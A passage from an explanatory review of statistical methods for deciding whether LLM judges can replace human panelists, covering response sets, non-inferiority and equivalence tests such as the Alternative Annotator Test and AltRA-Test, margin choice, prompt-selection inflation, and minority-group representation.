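Among measures that use only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that KL(panel‖judge) generally selected the best judges. It did almost as well as the response-set measure until people's β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, while measures based on majority labels did worse even when β was low. This recommendation is somewhat uncertain because a caption in the appendix reverses the two directions of KL divergence, and the code page recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. KL(panel‖judge) can also easily be infinite when a judge's probabilities come from only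 ten runs. An evaluator with only forced-choice votes should calculate both KL(panel‖judge) and Jensen–Shannon divergence and check whether they select the same judge.

Evaluators can also correct existing votes without asking every rater for a response set. They collect both a forced choice and a response set from some raters, estimate β from these pairs, and apply it to the other votes. According to the main text, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing β exactly, though the appendix gives the number as 200.

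### When people and judges resolve ties differently

A separate simulation by Guerdan and colleagues helps explain these results. They generated artificial ratings of 100 items by people and 50 judges, and varied how each group chose between verdicts it considered reasonable. All the agreement measures selected similarly good judges when both groups favored the same verdict, but measures based on majority labels did much worse when people favored one verdict and judges favored the other. Several judges could then tie for the best agreement score, even though some were much better at the actual task.

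The simulation is also evidence for rewriting the question before collecting more ratings. One rating per item on a fully specified task selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on a task that left ties unresolved.

A judge's way of resolving ties may not be stable. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that models changed their classification of the same ambiguous item nearly every time the researchers altered the prompt template or the order of the categories. An evaluator who estimates β for a judge should therefore use the exact prompt the judge will use later, and estimate β again after any change.

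### How far the evidence goes

The main weakness of the experiments is that no person supplied a response set. The researchers had real forced-choice votes from people, but simulated what else those people would have accepted, using a range of β values taken from the language models. If people's β is usually close to 0, forced choices lose little information about their views, and the case for collecting response sets from them is much weaker.

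The *ToxiREX* annotators' review of their disagreements is some evidence that people accept more than one verdict. However, annotators who recognized a colleague's reading as valid during the review might not have thought of it unprompted. A better test would ask the same panelists for both a forced choice and a response set on ordinary judging tasks, with enough time between the two that they don't remember their first answer.

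The simulated response sets are also unrealistic in two ways. Within each task, β is the same for every item. If it is 0.3, 30 percent of people would consider "toxic" a reasonable verdict even on a harmless reply that everyone voted "not toxic". In practice, β is probably much lower on clear items than on contested ones. On SNLI and MNLI, the simulation also assumes that some people who voted "contradiction" would accept the opposite verdict, "entailment", while people who voted "neutral" would accept nothing else. But a reader unsure whether a woman wearing headphones is listening to music is choosing between "entailment" and "neutral".

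The toxicity task probably exaggerates how often the problem arises, because the researchers deliberately chose comments that people disagreed on. In a typical sample of comments, more verdicts would be clear, so the choice of measure should matter less.

Another objection is that both jobs use response sets to define the correct result, which gives a measure based on response sets an advantage. That is appropriate for an operator who wants to block anything a sizable share of people could reasonably call toxic. But another operator may want to block only what most people would call toxic if they had to decide. For that operator, forced-choice votes are the right measure, and the judge should also make forced choices when in use. Some of the reported reversals occurred even when β was 0 for people, because the evaluation scored the judges on forced choices and then used their response sets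 for the job.

The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set has the same chance of choosing each verdict, but real panelists probably differ. When in doubt, a former content moderator may vote "toxic", while someone who worries about censorship may vote "not toxic". If there are no careless votes, such differences don't invalidate the formula for the whole population, because F can describe the average. The differences do matter when an evaluator estimates β from one group and applies it to votes from another. The people who supply both kinds of rating should therefore come from the same pool as the original panel, and preferably be the same people.

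### The cost of asking for response sets

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may be easier than forced choices on yes-or-no questions, since a panelist who finds both answers reasonable does not have to choose between them. With more options, a careful panelist has to consider each one separately. They did not measure the effort in either case.

Longer scales also require more data. A scale with *K* options has 2^*K* − 1 possible response sets, which is 31 on a five-point scale. The summary-quality tasks had only eight human ratings per summary, so the researchers reduced their five-point scales to two options and counted scores of 4 or 5 as positive. Their method does not cover continuous scores.

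According to the code page, even quick, careless response sets are good enough for choosing between judges. A result in the paper supports this only if the panelists' errors don't favor one judge over another. In the simulation, the errors were unrelated to the differences between the judges, but real errors may not be. If hurried panelists mark replies as toxic for quoting an insult, and one judge does the same, their errors will raise that judge's score.

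The closer the decision between two judges, the more double ratings the evaluator needs. Suppose 100 people give both kinds of rating, 60 of them vote "acceptable", and 15 of those 60 also consider "not acceptable" reasonable. The estimate of β is 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.36. In the ten-reply example, judge C is better than judge A for the filter only if β is at least 0.167, so the evaluator could not rule out judge A. With 200 double ratings in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.33, which is just far enough above the threshold to favor judge C.

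## Testing whether a judge can stand in for a panelist

An agreement score alone is not enough to decide whether to replace people with a judge. Several recent tests address this decision directly by putting the judge in a panelist's place and measuring whether the panel gets worse.

Most of these tests are non-inferiority tests. In an ordinary significance test, researchers start by assuming that the judge and the panelist are equally good, and a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to reject that. In a non-inferiority test, they start by assuming that the judge is worse by at least a margin they chose beforehand. The judge passes only if the data provide enough evidence to reject this assumption, so having too few items makes it harder to pass.

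### Comparing the judge with each panelist in turn

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses the leave-one-out approach. The evaluator sets one panelist aside and calculates, for each item, what share of the remaining panelists gave the same verdict as the judge and what share gave the same verdict as the excluded panelist. The judge or panelist with the higher share wins the item, and equal shares are a tie.

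The panelist's lead is the share of items the panelist wins minus the share the judge wins. The judge beats the panelist if a paired t-test across the items shows that this lead is significantly smaller than a margin, ε. The evaluator repeats the test for every panelist and corrects for the number of tests, since each one is another chance of a false win. The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of panelists it beats, is at least 0.5.

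The margin allows for a small loss of quality, which the lower cost of using a judge instead of a person may justify. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

The ten replies and five panelists of the running example give 50 comparisons:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wins | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Tie | 41 | 36 | 47 |
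| Panelist wins | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Judge C sides with the minority on items 5, 6 and 7 but never loses, because leaving out a member of the majority turns a 3–2 vote into a tie.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average advantage probability, the share of comparisons that the judge wins or ties. They prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict reaches the maximum of 1. Judge C, which opposes narrow majorities, also reaches 1, so the measure can't distinguish it from a judge that follows them.

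Ten replies are too few for a t-test. If there were 100 replies with votes in the same proportions, and all five panelists dissented equally often, a margin of 0.1 would let each of the three judges beat every panelist. Judge B would pass despite rejecting ten replies that the whole panel accepted, because it would win more comparisons against dissenters on other replies than it would lose on those ten. Without the margin, judge B would not beat any panelist.

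### How much depends on the margin

Calderon and colleagues tried the method on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. With plain instructions, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. All six models passed on star ratings of restaurants, and none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. When the prompt included four example ratings, two models passed on SummEval, bringing the number of datasets with at least one passing model to nine.

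Results also varied between questions about the same material. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed the test for questions about color, but they did poorly on questions about shape.

Almost every judge passed on almost every dataset when the margin ε was above 0.3, and almost every judge failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested values fall in between, where a different choice can change the decision. They are most lenient for experts, whose ratings are likely to be the best, because experts are expensive. An evaluator who hires experts because mistakes have serious consequences has a good reason to choose a smaller margin, and Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify.

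The test is also less reliable when most items have the same label. In SummEval, 89 percent of the majority scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B was the only model that passed on that question and the only one that gave 5 about as often as the experts did, yet its correlation with the experts across all of SummEval was just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass, and propose giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels.

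### Testing for equivalence

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which replacing a panelist with the judge must neither raise nor lower the panel's agreement by more than a set margin. The researchers calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel, then recalculate it with the judge in place of each panelist in turn. They repeat this on resampled sets of items and use two one-sided tests to check whether the average change in alpha is within the margin.

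The tested model passed on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The second result shows only that the data were not strong enough to establish equivalence, not that the model rated the statements differently from people.

The margin is again a weak point. According to Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, He and colleagues set it by multiplying the difference in alpha between two groups of people by a factor, but recommend no value for that factor. If the two groups have nearly the same alpha, the margin is close to zero and even a judge identical to a panelist will usually fail.

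### Replacing one vote on each item

Both tests need panelists who each rate many of the items, and a record of who cast which vote. Crowdsourced datasets often have neither. Omar and colleagues, a team that includes all three creators of the Alternative Annotator Test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet these requirements. Their own method, AltRA-Test, needs only three or more votes per item and doesn't use the panelists' identities. It repeats the following steps, 300 times in their main experiments:

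1. Draw items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw three human votes for each of these items.
3. Make a second, mixed panel by replacing one of the three votes at random with the judge's verdict.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.

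The judge passes if the result is positive in at least 95 percent of the rounds. The margin is

0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

so the mixed panel's disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, may be up to 10 percent higher than the human panel's. If the human alpha is 0.90, the mixed alpha may fall by 0.01. If it is 0.20, the mixed alpha may fall by 0.08. For panels of *k* votes, the margin is multiplied by 3/*k*, since one replaced vote has less effect on a larger panel.

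When the judge gives each verdict about as often as people do, the margin limits how often the judge can disagree with a panelist. A mixed panel of three has three pairs of votes, and two of them include the judge. Disagreement on the panel therefore rises by 10 percent when the judge disagrees with a panelist 15 percent more often than two panelists disagree with each other. In the running example, two panelists disagree on 30 percent of replies, so a judge could disagree with a panelist on up to 34.5 percent.

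On a very large set of replies with the same pattern of votes, the human alpha would be 0.40, and the mixed alpha would have to exceed 0.34 for a judge to pass. Judge A would raise alpha to 0.55, judge B to 0.43 and judge C to 0.48, so all three would pass. Judge B would need roughly 150 replies to have an even chance of passing. A judge that followed the majority except on items 1 and 9, where it contradicted a unanimous panel in opposite directions, would lower alpha to 0.28 and fail.

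Omar and colleagues checked the test on artificial items with known right answers, varying how often the people and the judge were wrong. With four possible verdicts and 200 items, the test passed 98 percent of the judges that were more accurate than people and about 1 percent of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88 percent of the more accurate judges. With only two possible verdicts, it passed 82 percent of them even with 200 items, so evaluators who ask yes-or-no questions need more items.

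One real dataset, CIFAR-10H, also has right answers, because the task is to identify what a small photograph shows. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on these photographs. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence for the test on tasks where the panel is nearly always right, as people were on 94 percent of these photographs. It is weaker evidence for the test on moral or safety ratings, where agreement is low and there may be no right answer.

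### How often judges pass

The main experiment covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which called for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 percent). In 49 of the 71, the mixed panel's alpha was higher than the human panel's.

Whether a judge passed the test depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed for restaurant star ratings. None passed when rating how lonely the writer of a text was. People had an alpha of 0.90 on that task, and the best judge reduced it to 0.61. None passed when rating persuasiveness either, although people agreed much less on that task (alpha of 0.31).

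For judges that passed with 300 items, the smallest sample on which each one passed averaged 115 items. This supports the claim that about 100 items are often enough, but the average excludes judges that failed at 300, and the smallest sample on which a judge passes depends partly on luck. Evaluators should therefore treat 100 items as a minimum.

The two datasets in the next table show how differently the same models can do on subjective tasks. Scruples contains real-life anecdotes with about 30 moral judgments each, chosen from five verdicts. DICES-350 is the collection of chatbot conversations that more than 100 people rated for safety. The table gives the mixed panel's alpha with the default prompt and with the highest-scoring prompt.

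| | Scruples, default | Scruples, highest | DICES-350, default | DICES-350, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

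On Scruples, the Gemini models passed and raised alpha well above the human level. They evidently gave the common moral verdict more reliably than a typical person did. That is useful for producing one label per anecdote but not for estimating how divided people are. In Russo and colleagues' study, models estimated this division poorly on similar dilemmas.

On DICES-350, the order is very different. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, scored highest, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about as low as random guessing would. If a judge ignored the conversations and picked verdicts at random, at the same rates as people, only one of the three pairs of votes would agree more often than chance, so the mixed alpha would be a third of the human alpha, or 0.07. Gemini 3.7 Flash probably wasn't guessing; a judge can score just as low by calling far more or far fewer conversations unsafe than people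 do.

Whether a model passes also depends on the test. With each model's best prompt, four of the 11 text models pass AltRA-Test on DICES-350, but nine pass the Alternative Annotator Test with a margin of 0.1. One of the nine is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which beats 81 percent of the raters. More models probably pass the Alternative Annotator Test because it counts raw matches, while AltRA-Test corrects for chance. Across nine datasets where both tests apply, they led to the same decision in 68 of 94 cases. Nobody knows which test was right in the other 26, because almost none of these datasets have right answers.

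### Choosing the prompt on the tested items

Omar and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt on every model: plain instructions, instructions with five examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over those three verdicts. They also used an automatic method to improve the prompts for open-weight models. The number of passes rises from 71 to 95 of 201 (47 percent) if a judge counts as passing when at least one of its prompts passes.

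This procedure probably inflates the number of passes. A judge at the limit of acceptability should pass about 5 percent of the time with one prompt, but with four independent attempts it would pass at least once 19 percent of the time. The actual increase should be smaller because the prompts share a model and a set of items, so their results tend to be correlated. However, Omar and colleagues' proof that false passes stay at or below 5 percent on large samples assumes that the prompt was fixed independently of the test items.

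Some of the improvement is real. The majority vote over prompts alone passed in 83 cases, which is half of the increase from 71 to 95, and it doesn't require choosing a different prompt for each judge after seeing the results. On DICES-350, adding examples improved all five Gemini and GPT-5.6 models, which would be unlikely if the examples had no effect.

Even so, three of the four passes on DICES-350 probably depend on the choice of prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two GPT-5.6 models passed with the five examples, the GPT-5.6 models only narrowly. With the default prompt, all three had a mixed alpha no higher than 0.16, the score with which Qwen3 14B failed.

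An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt and model on one set of items and running the test once on another. Testing 11 judges on the same 100 items and keeping whichever one passes gives 11 chances for a judge to pass by luck.

### When people barely agree

The margin grows as human agreement falls, so a useless judge can pass if people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that gave random verdicts never passed when the human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when alpha was below 0.05.

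This follows from the formula. A judge that guesses at the same rates as people reduces alpha by two thirds, and the test permits a reduction of 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The loss is smaller than this margin when the human alpha is below about 0.13, so a random judge would pass there with enough items. The cutoff in the simulations was lower because a limited sample makes it harder to prove that a small loss is within the margin.

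Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their own datasets, which account for 39 of the 201 combinations, fall below this. One is SOMOS, where people rate how natural synthetic speech sounds and have an alpha of 0.05. All seven audio models passed on SOMOS with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues say that a pass when alpha is this low means only that swapping in the judge will not change much. An evaluator can more usefully conclude that the panelists agree too little to test a judge at all, and that the instructions or the panel may need work first.

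A judge that agrees more with the panel may still share its mistakes. Omar and colleagues note that this problem limits every test that uses human votes as its standard.

### Following the larger group

A judge can also pass by adopting the largest group's views. Suppose 80 percent of the panelists belong to one group and 20 percent to another. Everyone in a group votes the same way, and the groups give opposite verdicts on 30 percent of replies. Two randomly chosen people then disagree on 9.6 percent of replies. A judge that always votes with the larger group disagrees with a random person on 6 percent, while one that always votes with the smaller group disagrees on 24 percent.

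The first judge passes easily and the second fails, although each perfectly represents its group. A real member of the smaller group would also fail in the judge's place. If the evaluator had recruited equal numbers from both groups, two random panelists would disagree on 15 percent of replies, and so would either judge and a random panelist, so both judges would pass.

Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten annotators split into two groups, with splits ranging from nine-to-one to five-to-five. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes when they were noisier than the people. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if they made fewer errors than people did by the smaller group's standard.

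One remedy is to run the test separately within each group, using only that group's human votes. DICES-350 makes this possible because every rater rated every conversation and reported their age, education, gender and race. Omar and colleagues defined 13 overlapping groups from these demographics and retested the four judges that had passed with the whole pool. Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups.

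These failures are weak evidence that the models serve Latinx users worse. All of them were close to the threshold. Latinx raters also had the highest alpha, 0.25, which made the standard stricter because a judge had to preserve more agreement and was allowed to lose less of it. Showing that a judge agrees less with one group than another would require comparing the groups directly.

Passing in all 13 groups is not very informative here either, because in eight of them the human alpha was below the recommended minimum of 0.2. Among White raters it was only 0.14, barely above the level at which a random judge could pass with enough items. The result also depends on panel size. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test on the whole pool with panels of ten votes instead of three, three more judges passed on DICES-350.

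Requiring a pass in every group also makes a good judge more likely to fail. A judge with an 88 percent chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would pass in all of them only 19 percent of the time. The groups in DICES-350 overlap, so the actual figure would be higher, but passing still gets harder as the number of groups grows. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which groups matter for the intended use.

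The larger burden is collecting enough votes. Each group needs at least three votes per reply, on about 100 replies or more. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool and the evaluator recruits at random, the evaluator needs 52 people per reply for a 90 percent chance of getting at least three from that group. Recruiting a fixed number from each group takes far fewer votes. Three people from each of five groups give 15 votes per reply, or 1,500 votes for 100 replies.

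### Failing judges that agree too much

Many datasets don't record which group a rater belongs to. For those, Omar and colleagues propose an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, which also fails a judge if it raises alpha by more than the margin. They reason that if a judge makes the panel more consistent, it hides some of the variation among people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro would almost certainly fail this version of the test on Scruples, where it raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. On DICES-350, Gemma 3 12B similarly fails the equivalence test from He and colleagues, but it passes easily if the test checks only for a fall in agreement.

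The equivalence version needs far more data. Omar and colleagues raised the allowed change from 10 to 12.5 percent of human disagreement because hardly any judge could pass at 10. Even then, simulated judges with exactly the same error rate as people passed only 7 percent of the time with 100 items and 52 percent with 300. A judge that fails may therefore be worse than people, better than them or just like them.

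A pass can also mislead, because alpha does not show which replies draw disagreement. With the 12.5 percent margin and enough replies, judges A and C from the running example would fail because they raise agreement too much. Only judge B would pass, because it rejects a reply that all five panelists accepted, which keeps the panel's overall agreement close to the human level.

### Preserving what panelists share or representing each group

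Omar and colleagues defend the standard version of the test by pointing to how people use most labels. Training a model or scoring its replies usually requires one target per item. For this purpose, the judgment on which panelists converge is what matters, and a judge that gives it more reliably than a person does is an improvement. They add that we can't tell from varied votes alone whether a dissenting panelist held a minority view or was careless, so a test that rewarded judges for reproducing all the variation would also reward them for reproducing mistakes.

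This defense works well when a written policy settles the verdict, but it is less convincing when the people most affected by a reply are a small part of the panel. Calderon and colleagues observe that when people rate hate speech, often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices that something is offensive. If the votes are pooled, a judge can miss every such case and still pass by agreeing with the rest of the panel often enough. The "shared" judgment, and therefore the result, also depends partly on whom the evaluator recruited, as the example with two groups showed.

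Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to panelists from minority groups, or giving the AI judge more credit for matching a verdict of "offensive". Either change requires the evaluator to decide openly whose judgment should count for more. Pooling the votes by default favors whichever group supplied the most.

How much this matters depends on whether group membership predicts how people vote. In DICES-350 it seems to predict votes only weakly. If the demographic groups held clearly different views, people should agree more within their own group than across the whole pool, but alpha ranges from 0.14 to 0.25 within groups, compared with 0.20 for everyone. These averages could still hide real differences on particular conversations, such as jokes about one ethnic group. By contrast, a pooled test on the contentment ratings that Wong and colleagues collected in Mexico City and Kuala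 Lumpur would mostly measure which city supplied more raters.
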